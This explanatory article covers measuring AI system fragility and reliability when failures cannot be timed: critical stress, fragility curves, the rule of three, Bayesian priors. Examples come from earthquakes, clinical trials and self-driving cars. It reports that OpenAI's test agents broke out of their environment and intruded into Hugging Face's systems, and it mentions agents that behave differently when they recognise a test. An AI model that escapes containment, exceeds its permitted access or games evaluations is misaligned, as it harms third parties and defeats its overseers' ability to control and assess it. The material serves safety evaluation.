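# Measuring the fragility of AI systems when the time of a failure cannot be predicted

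## What can be measured when the time of failure is unknown

Fragility is how easily a system reaches a specified failure. Engineers measure it especially when they cannot predict when the failure will happen. AI developers faced such a case in July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing (programs in which a language model plans and carries out actions on a computer) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, and only on 20 July concluded that its agents were the likely cause.

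Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI needed a week to recognise the failure in its own test environment, so it could hardly have predicted the date.

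Earthquake scientists are in the same position. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and that it does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. By its definition, a prediction must give the date and time, the place and the magnitude. Engineers who design buildings therefore study how much shaking a building can take before it collapses, which they can do in advance without knowing when an earthquake will happen.

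### Terms

Evaluators need to define failure before they can measure fragility. Margalef, Mayoral and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Fragility*, call this step non-negotiable, because any vagueness about what counts as failure makes the measurement vague too. Failure is harder to define for an AI system than for a bridge. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it by invalid reasoning, and count it as a success when a system notices that it cannot support a conclusion and passes the matter to a human. An evaluator who scores only final answers could easily reverse both judgments, and would then measure a different fragility for the same system.

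**Stress** is the load, disturbance or difficulty that can cause the failure, such as shaking for a building, or a very long task or a manipulative request for an AI agent. A building that survives a strong earthquake has undergone stress without failure. **Demand frequency** is how often stress of a given size arrives. For example, shaking of the same strength is far more frequent in Tokyo than in Madrid. Earthquake engineers call demand frequency the "hazard", and the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network (PNSN) page *Earthquake Prediction* describes a hazard analysis as one that considers the rates of all possible earthquakes in an area. Statisticians, however, use "hazard rate" to mean the failure rate, defined below.

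**Exposure** is the amount of use over which failures are counted, measured in hours, miles, tasks or queries. Driving a thousand miles on ice is the same exposure as driving a thousand miles on dry roads, but the demand on the system is very different. The **failure rate** is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, given that the system has not yet failed.

A count of failures gives a failure rate only if the exposure, such as the number of test runs, is also known. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If there were 80 such failures, the rate would be one in 1,250 runs if OpenAI ran 100,000 tests,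 but one in 125,000 if it ran 10 million. The allegation doesn't include the number of runs, so we can't tell which rate is closer to the truth. Pan and colleagues describe this as a general defect of AI incident records. They write that people rarely record exposure, "so counts are not rates". The count may also be too low. AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

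A low failure rate can mean that a system is tough or that it has rarely been exposed to stress. A wine glass in a locked cabinet has a failure rate close to zero, but it is as fragile as an identical glass on the table.

**Robustness** is the ability to keep working under stress, or when some assumption behind the design turns out wrong. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, similarly describes a robust system as one that maintains its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. Robustness is nearly the opposite of fragility, but a system can be neither very robust nor fragile. For example, a translation program that loses a tenth of its accuracy on dialect is not very robust to dialect, but it may still be far from fragile if the stated failure is an unintelligible translation.

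**Reliability** is the probability of working without failure for a stated exposure under stated conditions. An assistant that answers English tax questions for a year without a mistake is reliable in that job, but it may fail the first time someone asks in Welsh, in which case it was never robust. The conditions matter in the July case because OpenAI disabled certain safeguards in its evaluations to measure what the models could do, and it stresses that the settings do not resemble its production environments. A failure rate from those tests therefore can't be used to estimate the rate among ordinary users, which could be higher or lower.

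**Resilience** is the capacity to recover after damage. A server that crashes every night and restarts within a second is unreliable but resilient. Margalef and colleagues compare two bars that bear the same force. Neither breaks, so neither is fragile, but one stays bent and only the other, which springs back to its shape, is resilient. Usage varies. NIST first applies "resilient" to systems that withstand unexpected events, which is closer to robustness, and a few lines later describes resilience as the return to normal function.

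**Risk** combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity, often by multiplying them. A failure with probability 0.1 that costs $1,000 and a failure with probability 0.0001 that costs $1 million both carry an expected loss of $100, although the first is a thousand times more likely. A failure with no harmful consequences carries no risk, however fragile the system is.

### Why nobody can give the date

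People give "unpredictable" as the reason for three quite different situations, and the remedy depends on which of them holds.

In the simplest case, the failure rate is a known constant λ, but individual failures are still random. The probability of surviving an exposure t is exp(−λt). The probability of surviving a further t after surviving s is exp(−λ(s + t)) divided by exp(−λs), which is again exp(−λt). Because this doesn't depend on s, statisticians call a constant failure rate memoryless. An old component with such a rate is as reliable as a new one, and a long period without failures doesn't change the probability of a failure in the next t.

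*Failure Rate*, a page by the engineers' association IEEE, describes a wear-out phase in which the failure rate rises as fatigue and corrosion build up. Engineers usually model this with the Weibull distribution, a family of curves with a "shape" parameter. The failure rate falls with age if the shape is below 1, stays constant if it is 1, and rises if it is above 1. The table compares a component that has a constant rate of one failure per 1,000 hours with one that wears out, which has a shape of 3 and survives t hours with probability exp(−(t/1,000)³). In both cases, 63% of components have failed by 1,000 hours.

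| | Constant rate | Wearing part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a new component survives 100 hours | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| Chance that a component aged 1,000 hours survives 100 more | 90.5% | 71.8% |
| Time by which 10% have failed | 105 hours | 472 hours |
| Time by which 90% have failed | 2,303 hours | 1,320 hours |

With the constant rate, the last of the middle 80% of failures comes about 22 times as late as the first. The rate is already known exactly, so better data would not narrow that range. For the wearing part, the last comes less than 3 times as late as the first, so a maintenance crew can avoid most failures by replacing the part at 400 hours, without knowing when a particular part would have broken.

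Seismologists mostly treat earthquakes as occurring at a constant rate. USGS explains that they take the average rate of past events and assume it will continue. At a rate of one large earthquake per century, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%, and it is still 26% after 30 years without one. The constant rate is a simplification, because strain builds up in the rock between earthquakes, which suggests that the rate rises with the time since the last one. According to an older USGS page, scientists use strain measurements to calculate when a fault will reach its breaking point, but in the United States only the San Andreas fault system has adequate records for this method.

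The rate itself may also be unknown. Some faults have no historical record, so seismologists infer a rate from how fast the two sides slip past each other. For a new AI system, there is often no similar measurement to use. Suppose a developer cannot tell whether an agent commits some serious failure once in 1,000 tasks or once in 100,000. The chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 tasks is then either 63% or 1%. More testing would eventually show which rate is right, but it would not reduce the randomness that remains once the rate is known.

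Testing helps much less when the failure rate keeps changing, because old results describe a system or situation that no longer exists. The rate may change because the system changes, people use it differently, or an adversary changes tactics. Wear also changes the rate, but it follows a known course because thousands of similar bearings have already worn out. A language model's parameters do not wear out, but its failure rate changes when somebody changes something, and engineers cannot predict those changes by fitting a curve to earlier models. Pan and colleagues say that evidence from an earlier configuration may lose its validity whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow changes, and they ask developers to document each change and retest whatever it affects. A system that updates itself as it works adds to the problem, because under their scheme every update it keeps counts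 as a new version that must be qualified again.

All three situations occur at once in AI systems. A fixed model that picks its words partly at random and receives the same mix of independent tasks every day fails at a nearly constant rate. The rate of serious failures is usually unknown. The rate also changes, because within months the developer replaces the model or users give it longer tasks and wider permissions. This change is probably the biggest obstacle to forecasting, because it limits how much exposure anyone can gather before the evidence goes out of date.

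### Separating fragility from demand frequency

The probability of failure over some period has two ingredients, and an identity from elementary probability theory, the law of total probability, pulls them apart:

P(failure) = Σ P(failure | stress = s) × P(stress = s)

The sum runs over all levels of stress s, including no stress. Fragility is P(failure | stress = s), the probability of failure given that level, and demand frequency is P(stress = s), the probability that the level occurs. The identity holds because each period is assigned exactly one level (for earthquakes, this could be the strongest shaking of the year), so failures at different levels do not overlap and their probabilities can be added. If stress varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

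Margalef and colleagues illustrate it with invented figures for two countries. In Japan the probability of an earthquake is 0.2, and a building collapses with probability 0.3 if one occurs. In Spain the probability of an earthquake is 0.05 and that of collapse, given an earthquake, is 0.6. Without an earthquake nothing collapses. This gives

Japan: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.06

Spain: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.03

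The Spanish buildings are twice as fragile in an earthquake, but they collapse half as often because earthquakes are rarer there. Someone who looked only at the record of collapses would wrongly conclude that Spain's buildings are sturdier.

Separating the two probabilities also lets us calculate what would happen if they were combined differently. Spanish buildings in Japan would collapse with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and Japanese buildings in Spain with probability 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. In either country, Japanese buildings are half as likely to collapse as Spanish ones. If the probability of an earthquake in Spain rose from 0.05 to 0.1, buildings in the two countries would be equally likely to collapse, even though the buildings themselves had not changed.

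The conditional probability isolates fragility only if the size of the stress is specified. The example treats all earthquakes alike, but Japanese earthquakes might be stronger on average than Spanish ones. The 0.3 and the 0.6 would then partly reflect the strength of the shaking, and would understate how much tougher the Japanese buildings are. Earthquake engineers therefore plot the probability of failure against the strength of shaking, on a graph called a fragility curve.

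Margalef and colleagues include both quantities among their five measures of fragility. The total probability can be estimated without a theory of what causes the failure. For example, the share of years that a country has spent at war is an estimate of its probability of war, if the future resembles the past. The total probability also reflects changes in demand frequency, which the conditional probability misses. But a total estimated from past records doesn't show what to repair. By contrast, a city that knows how its buildings respond to shaking can decide whether to reinforce them against earthquakes or spend the money on fireproofing.

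For AI, the proviso about the future is the weak point, especially when there are adversaries. Suppose a safety filter never fails on ordinary requests but fails half the time on one odd type of request. If that type makes up one request in 10,000, the filter fails on one request in 20,000. Then an attacker discovers the odd type and sends it until it makes up one request in 100. The filter now fails on one request in 200, a hundredfold increase, though its fragility hasn't changed. The frequency of earthquakes doesn't depend on how weak buildings are, but attackers look for weak filters, so demand frequency depends partly on fragility and past demand is a poor guide to future demand.

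A developer can still measure how often the filter fails on each type of request by sending those requests deliberately, without forecasting how often they will arrive. These measurements support some conclusions even when the frequency of demand is unknown. If one system fails less often than another at every level of stress, its total probability of failure is lower under any demand the two share. The total is also a weighted average of the conditional probabilities of failure at each level, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the probability of failure is at most 0.02 at every level of stress the system can meet, the total is at most 0.02, whatever an attacker sends. The developer needs a measurement at every such level to use this bound. An evaluation that never gives agents an opportunity to leave the test environment, for example, does not measure what they do when they have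 one.

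## Five ways to express how easily a system fails

The same AI system can seem tough or fragile, depending on which quantity an evaluator reports. Margalef and colleagues sort these quantities into five measures: critical stress, damage condition, conditional probability of failure, unconditional probability of failure, and composite index. They start from a function d = f(s), which gives the damage d to a system under stress s. Damage increases with stress, and the system fails once damage reaches a stated threshold d*.

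Damage also depends on the system's own features and on outside conditions such as temperature, so a tester comparing two systems has to hold those conditions fixed. For an AI agent, the conditions include its instructions and the tools it can use.

### Critical stress

The critical stress s* is the smallest stress that causes the failure:

s* = min{s : f(s) ≥ d*}

One way to express how easily a system fails is to give the smallest stress that breaks it. The lower this threshold, the more fragile the system. Materials scientists find it by loading a sample until it snaps. *Big Is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to large construction projects, and counts an investment as broken when its ratio of benefits to costs falls below 1. If planners expect a dam to bring benefits of 1.4 times its cost, a cost overrun of more than 40% breaks it. If they expect 1.1 times,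 an overrun of more than 10% does.

For an AI classifier, the critical stress is the size of the smallest change to an input that flips the output. Suppose a spam filter measures two features of an email, x and y, and blocks the email if 3x + 4y − 10 is positive. An email with x = 4 and y = 2 scores 10. Its critical stress is its shortest distance from the line where the score is zero, which is 10/√(3² + 4²) = 2. The critical stress of a large neural network is rarely this easy to calculate, so testers search for small changes that flip the output. The critical stress is at most the size of the smallest such change they find.

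Changing the unit of stress can reverse the ranking of two systems by fragility. Ansar and colleagues repeat an example from the writer Nassim Taleb, in which it takes a stone twice a cat's weight to kill the cat, but a boulder only half an elephant's weight to kill the elephant. For a cat of 4 kg and an elephant of 5,000 kg, the critical stresses are 8 kg and 2,500 kg. The elephant is therefore tougher than the cat in kilograms but more fragile relative to its size.

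### The Fragility Index of clinical trials

Medical statisticians have probably the cleanest measure of critical stress, because they can define the failure exactly and count the stress in whole patients. A trial usually counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. In *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014) treat the loss of significance as the failure. In the group with fewer events, such as heart attacks, they change one patient at a time from "no event" to "event" until the p-value reaches 0.05. The Fragility Index is the number of patients they change.

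They compare two invented trials of drugs against heart attacks, a small one with 100 patients in each group and a large one with 4,000. The last two rows of the table continue their calculation.

| Heart attacks added to the drug group | Small trial: drug vs placebo | p-value | Large trial: drug vs placebo | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 vs 9 | 0.02 | 200 vs 250 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2 vs 9 | 0.06 | 201 vs 250 | 0.02 |
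| 8 | 9 vs 9 | 1.00 | 208 vs 250 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 10 vs 9 | 1.00 | 209 vs 250 | 0.054 |

The two trials start with the same p-value, but the small one has an index of 1 and the large one an index of 9. As with the cat and the elephant, dividing by size reverses the ranking, because one patient is 0.5% of the small trial and nine patients are 0.11% of the large one.

The index was often low in real trials. Walsh and colleagues examined 399 statistically significant results from leading medical journals and found a median index of 8, with a quarter of the trials at 3 or below. *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19* (Itaya, Isobe and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 4 in 47 trials. The index is hard to interpret without some idea of how much stress could plausibly occur, so Walsh and colleagues compared it with the number of patients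 the researchers had lost track of, whose outcomes were therefore unknown. In 53% of the 306 trials that clearly reported this number, it was larger than the index.

LIMIT-2, a trial of magnesium for suspected heart attacks, had 2,316 patients, a p-value of 0.04 and a fragility index of 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. The case illustrates the danger of relying on a fragile result, although the p-value was already a warning. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Fragility measures for typical cases* that the index rests on largely the same concept as the p-value. The index's advantage is that doctors can picture a patient more easily than a probability.

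Alexander and colleagues have a different objection, which applies to critical stress in general. The index is based on the smallest change that overturns the result, so it depends on the most influential patients, who may be unusual. In data on 1,629 smokers, those who quit were more likely to die during the study (p = 0.01), though the link largely disappears once the analysis allows for how long people had smoked. Changing the outcomes of 6 people removes the statistical significance, but all 6 must come from the 102 who quit and died. Alexander and colleagues propose measuring instead how large a randomly chosen group must be before most such groups contain enough people to overturn the result. In this data, the group must have 21 people.

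For AI, the choice between the two versions depends on where the stress comes from. An attacker searches for the weakest point, so the minimum is the right measure for attacks. Stress from typographical errors or bad microphones isn't aimed at the weakest point, so the minimum overstates the system's fragility to it.

AI developers can use the index the same way doctors do. If an old model fails 9 of 100 safety tests and a new one fails 1 of 100, the same numbers as in the small trial, one more failure by the new model would make the improvement statistically insignificant.

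The word "fragility" has different meanings elsewhere. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) uses "Fragility Index" for a measure of confident mistakes by classifiers. This measure does not involve changing patients' outcomes. In the physics of glass, fragility is how quickly a liquid thickens as it cools towards the solid state.

### Damage condition

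An evaluator can also fix the stress at some level s₀ and check whether the system fails:

M = 1 if f(s₀) ≥ d*, and M = 0 otherwise

One way to express how easily a system fails is to report whether it withstands a fixed stress. Engineers test bridges this way by parking heavy trucks at their critical points, and regulators test banks by working out whether they would survive a hypothetical recession. The AI equivalent is a pass-or-fail red-team test, in which testers play the attacker and try a fixed set of manipulative requests.

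The evaluator needs to know only what happens at s₀, so the test takes little effort. But the result is the same for a bridge that would carry twice the load and one that would collapse under one more truck. Margalef and colleagues advise evaluators to fix whichever quantity changes abruptly and measure the one that varies smoothly. A ceramic plate is either whole or broken, while the force on it can take any value, so the critical stress is more informative. If the same few stresses recur, as with a legal weight limit for trucks, a test at those levels makes more sense.

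Critical stress and damage condition are deterministic measures, based on the assumption that the same stress always does the same damage. This is not quite true of ceramics, because invisible air bubbles make identical-looking samples break at different loads. It is usually false for language models, which pick their words partly at random. A model that gives in to a certain manipulative request 10% of the time can therefore pass a test by luck. It has a 90% chance of passing one test and a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing 20 independent tests in a row.

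### Conditional and unconditional probability

An evaluator who cannot predict when a system will fail can still report how often it fails at a given stress, P(failure | stress = s). The evaluator needs a way to measure the stress and enough repeated trials at that level, but does not need to know why some trials fail and others don't. Engineers use this measure for steel buildings in fires, transmission towers in wind and rain, and structures in earthquakes.

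An AI counterpart treats the length of a task as the stress, measured by the time a human expert would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, which tests AI models, reports the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed with a chosen probability. The estimate comes from a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The 50% time horizon combines two of the five measures, because it is a critical stress read off a curve of conditional probabilities.

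The unconditional probability, P(failure), combines fragility with demand frequency. It is the only one of the five measures that needs that frequency, which can be measured directly or already be reflected in a record of past failures. Economists use this probability for banking crises. For an AI agent, it is the share of all customers' tasks that end in the stated failure.

### Two agents whose curves cross

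The choice of measure matters most when two systems' curves of failure against stress cross, so that neither system is tougher at every stress level. In a hypothetical example with two coding agents, the failure is deleting data the agent was told to keep, and the stress is the length of the task.

| Length of task | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A fails | 4% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
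| Agent B fails | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | 50% |

Agent A is somewhat careless on every task. Agent B is very careful until it loses track of its instructions on a long one. Either agent can come out as the more fragile, whichever of the four measures we use:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | More fragile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical stress: shortest tested task with at least 10% failures | 4 hours | 8 hours | A |
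| Critical stress: shortest tested task with at least 25% failures | none up to 8 hours | 8 hours | B |
| Damage condition: more than 5% failures at 2 hours? | yes | no | A |
| Damage condition: more than 25% failures at 8 hours? | no | yes | B |
| Conditional probability at 4 hours | 12% | 8% | A |
| Conditional probability at 8 hours | 20% | 50% | B |
| Unconditional probability, mostly short tasks | 6.1% | 2.1% | A |
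| Unconditional probability, equal shares of all four lengths | 11.0% | 15.1% | B |

"Mostly short" means that 60% of tasks take 1 hour, 30% take 2, 9% take 4 and 1% take 8. For agent B this gives 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.09 × 8% + 0.01 × 50% = 2.1%.

A customer who gives agents only 1-hour and 8-hour tasks can choose between agents A and B using q, the share of tasks that take 8 hours. Agent A fails on 4% + 16q% of all tasks and agent B on 0.5% + 49.5q%. The two rates are equal at q = 3.5/33.5, or about 10%. Agent B is safer below that share and agent A above it. A rough estimate of q is enough if q is clearly far from 10%.

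Curves of real models may cross too. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. Claude therefore looks tougher at 50% but slightly more fragile at 80%. Two points determine a logistic curve, and the curves through these points cross at a task length of about 46 minutes, where both models succeed on roughly three quarters of tasks.

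The crossing could easily be an artefact. The range of uncertainty for the 50% horizon ran from 75 to 350 minutes for the OpenAI model and from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours for Claude, and the two models' 80% horizons were only 5 minutes apart. The estimates also come from an older set of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with its new task set, each horizon changed somewhat, though mostly within the earlier ranges.

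### Which measures survive unpredictable timing

If failures occur at random but at a known constant rate, all the measures still work, because chance affects only the timing of failures. The unconditional probability is then the easiest to obtain, since it follows directly from the rate.

Testers can't estimate the unconditional probability of failure if nobody knows how often the stress occurs. They can still measure the critical stress, the damage condition and the conditional probability, because they apply the stress themselves. For example, they can give both coding agents a hundred 8-hour tasks even if no customer has yet asked for one. They can also compute a composite index, but they can't check it against failures that haven't happened yet.

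If the rate keeps changing, which measurements stay valid depends on what is changing. When customers move from mostly short tasks to equal shares of all lengths, agent B's unconditional probability rises from 2.1% to 15.1%, but every number in the table of its failures by task length stays correct. When the developer replaces the model, all the measurements become out of date. Testers can repeat their stress tests within days, but they have to start the record of failures in ordinary use again from nothing. When an attacker invents a new kind of request, no one has tested the system against it, so none of the measures reflect it, except a composite index if one of its indicators happens to.

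### When failures are too rare to measure

Margalef and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much a measure reveals about the causes of failure and how easy it is to construct. The deterministic measures give the most insight but require the most knowledge. The conditional probability requires knowing only the main source of stress, and the unconditional probability doesn't require even that. Machine learning pushes evaluators towards the measures that are easier to construct, because a model trained on enough data can predict failures well without revealing what causes them.

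Causal insight shows what to repair, as in the earthquake example. Margalef and colleagues add the example of wildfires. A city can clear brush to make fires rarer and weaker, or replace wooden roofs so that houses withstand fires better. Similarly, a developer whose AI agents sometimes break out of the test environment can close network connections to remove opportunities to escape, or retrain the agents not to use such opportunities.

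The trade-off is real, but a deterministic measure does not require a complete understanding of the process, contrary to what Margalef and colleagues say. A technician can load a bar until it snaps without any theory of fracture. Theory becomes necessary when applying the result to a lower temperature or a thicker bar.

Their warning about rare failures is more serious. Both the deterministic and the probabilistic measures are calculated from data on failures, which can come from records, experiments or simulations. They call these measures "highly unreliable" when the system has never failed, or fails extremely rarely, and nobody can simulate the process realistically. Testers can sometimes avoid this problem by raising the stress until failures become common. This works for an agent that deletes data, which can be tested on a spare computer, but it is much harder for failures that involve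 thousands of interacting agents, or an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

For such cases, Margalef and colleagues suggest a composite index. It combines several indicators x₁, x₂, … that supposedly go along with fragility, usually as a weighted average:

M = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

An index needs only indicators and a choice of weights. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has measured the fragility of states with 44 indicators in five dimensions. These cover both the risks a state faces and its capacity to cope with them, so the index mixes demand frequency with fragility. The World Bank mainly uses a weighted score for the quality of policies and institutions, and classifies countries below 3.0 as fragile. Margalef and colleagues remark that if such an index gave Somalia 2 and Nigeria 4, we could infer that Somalia is more fragile, but not what the two-point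 difference means.

An index can even rank AI models in the wrong order. Suppose it averages three grades from 0 to 6, where higher is better: resistance to manipulation, quality of monitoring, and strictness of permissions. Model X gets 2, 5 and 5, for a score of 4. Model Y gets 4, 1 and 1, for a score of 2. If the failure is that a stranger talks the model into insulting a customer, monitoring and permissions may do nothing to prevent it. Model Y is then harder to make fail, despite having half the score. The ranking reverses if resistance to manipulation receives more than two thirds of the total weight, but the index gives no basis for choosing that weight because its designers never had to specify a failure.

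An average can hide a weakness even when every number in it measures the right thing. An image classifier that gets 90% of blurred pictures right in each of ten categories has the same average as one that gets every picture right in nine categories and every picture wrong in the tenth. *FragileFlow* (2026) finds that when language and vision models are under disturbance, some categories consistently lose probability to the same wrong answers, and average robustness scores often don't show this.

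*State Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, separates the question of whether a state is fragile from why it is. It identifies fragility by how strongly an economy or political system responds to shocks. This seems a better model for AI than a long list of indicators. A developer can measure how much an agent's behaviour worsens when tasks get longer or instructions conflict, and then examine whether monitoring or training explains the change.

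A composite index can still help developers decide which systems to test first. To know what a score means, they would have to check how often models with that score fail, but they use the index because they lack that data. They could instead check the scores against milder, more frequent failures. If models that score 2 ignore instructions five times as often as models that score 4, the index has some predictive value. The developers would still have to assume that rare, serious failures follow the same pattern.

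## What a record without failures proves

An evaluator who has never seen a system fail still has one piece of evidence, the amount of use without a failure. From this, the evaluator can rule out only failure rates so high that a failure would almost certainly have been seen by now, and cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Statisticians conventionally rule out every p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

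(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

Under the **rule of three**, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. If an AI agent completes 300 test tasks without leaving its test environment, the upper bound on its probability of leaving is about 1 in 100 per task. The approximation is slightly too high for short records. After 10 clean trials the exact bound is 26% rather than 30%, but after 100 it is 2.95%, close to 3%. The rule also works for hours or miles, because exp(−λt) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t, where λ is the bound on the failure rate and t is the time or distance without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

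Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% if the true rate were above the bound, which is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. Suppose some agents never fail at a certain task and others, the faulty ones, fail 3% of the time. A faulty agent passes 100 trials in a row with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. If half of all agents are faulty, 4.5% of those that pass are faulty. If 90% are faulty, 30% of those that pass are. How much confidence a pass justifies therefore depends on what we had reason to believe before the test.

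The rule also holds only if the evaluator notices every failure. If she notices only half of them, a clean record of n trials gives a bound of 6/n. This is a realistic worry for AI, since OpenAI took a week to recognise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Why testing cannot prove that flight software is safe

Aviation engineers often aim for at most one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. By the rule of three, they would need 3 × 10⁹ hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

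Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument at NASA with a target ten times stricter. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy should expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the expected wait is still 114 years, and Butler and Finelli remark that testers can rarely afford more than 10 copies of such expensive systems.

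Software doesn't wear out, as Butler and Finelli acknowledge, and a program either contains a bug or doesn't. It still has a failure rate because a bug causes a failure only when an input triggers it, and the outside world supplies the inputs more or less at random. If each input triggers a failure with probability p and the program receives K inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or approximately 1 − exp(−Kpt). This is the constant failure rate again, with λ = Kp. A flight computer that handles 10 inputs a second can meet the target only if p is below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

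The number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. If a system received only one input a month, and a tester could test one every tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years would shrink to 16 days. Butler and Finelli doubt that this helps with real-time systems, since slower systems usually do more work on each input, and the tester also has to check whether each answer is correct. AI agents have the same problem. A single task can take hours, and a person may need longer to check the result than the agent needed to produce it.

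According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating safety-critical software at the strictest safety level, but another part of the standard recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Testing works well for more modest targets. To show that an agent deletes protected data in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, a developer needs 300,000 clean tasks. A thousand copies that each complete one task an hour would finish in less than two weeks, and the next section explains ways to need fewer trials. Whether a clean record is enough depends on how rare the failure has to be. For an agent that could seriously damage other people's systems, 1 in 100,000 may be far too often.

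### The chance that a clean record continues

People who rely on a system usually want to know whether it will keep working, rather than an upper bound on its failure rate. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) concluded that after t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is only about one half.

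Their argument is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what someone believes about the failure rate λ before seeing any evidence. The prior here is flat, which means that it gives equal weight to equal ranges of λ. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability exp(−λt). Multiplying the flat prior by this probability, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the updated belief

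density of λ after t clean hours = t exp(−λt)

The chance of surviving a further s hours is the average of exp(−λs) under this density:

∫ exp(−λs) × t exp(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s)

When s = t, this probability is one half. A year without a failure supports a 50% chance of a second year without one, but a 99.7% chance of no failure the next day. To be 99% sure of a year without a failure, we would first need 99 years without one.

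When λ is unknown, a long period without failures makes high values of λ less plausible, even though it doesn't improve the system. This is consistent with the memoryless property of a constant failure rate. If λ were known, a clean period wouldn't change the chance of a failure in the next period.

The flat prior also makes a common misreading of the rule of three correct. Under the updated belief, the probability that λ exceeds 3/t is exp(−3), or about 5%. When Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods for self-driving cars, the required distances differed by exactly one mile. Someone who reads a 95% confidence bound as a 95% probability is therefore, in effect, assuming a flat prior.

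But there is no particular reason to believe in a flat prior, which makes a rate between 0 and 1 failures per hour no more likely than a rate between 1,000 and 1,001. Another common prior, with a density proportional to 1/√λ, gives a 71% chance of surviving another t hours, compared with 50% under the flat prior. When the evidence contains no failures, the choice of prior can determine the answer.

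### 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the classical method to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for self-driving cars is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years.

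The table shows how often a fleet that was exactly as dangerous as human drivers would nevertheless have a clean record.

| Miles driven | Deaths expected at the human rate | Chance of no deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 million | 0.2 | 80% |
| 100 million | 1.1 | 34% |
| 275 million | 3.0 | 5% |
| 500 million | 5.5 | 0.4% |

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues reported that Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. Covering that distance without a death would have been weak evidence about the cars' death rate, because human drivers would have done the same four times out of five. Waymo had also driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation, but those miles count as evidence only to the extent that the simulation resembles real traffic.

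It takes many more miles to show that the cars are somewhat better than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues report that the RAND method requires about 5 billion miles to establish a 20% improvement. Over that distance, we should expect 54 deaths at the human rate and 43 at the improved rate, a difference barely too large to attribute to chance.

Showing that a fleet has fewer crashes than human drivers takes much less time than showing that it causes fewer deaths, because crashes are far more common. If a failure is 100 times as frequent, the test takes a hundredth of the miles. But to conclude from fewer crashes that the fleet also causes fewer deaths, we must assume that its crashes are no more deadly than those of human drivers. This is plausible if the cars drive more slowly, but less so if they avoid small collisions and occasionally misjudge a dangerous one.

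### Priors that assume less

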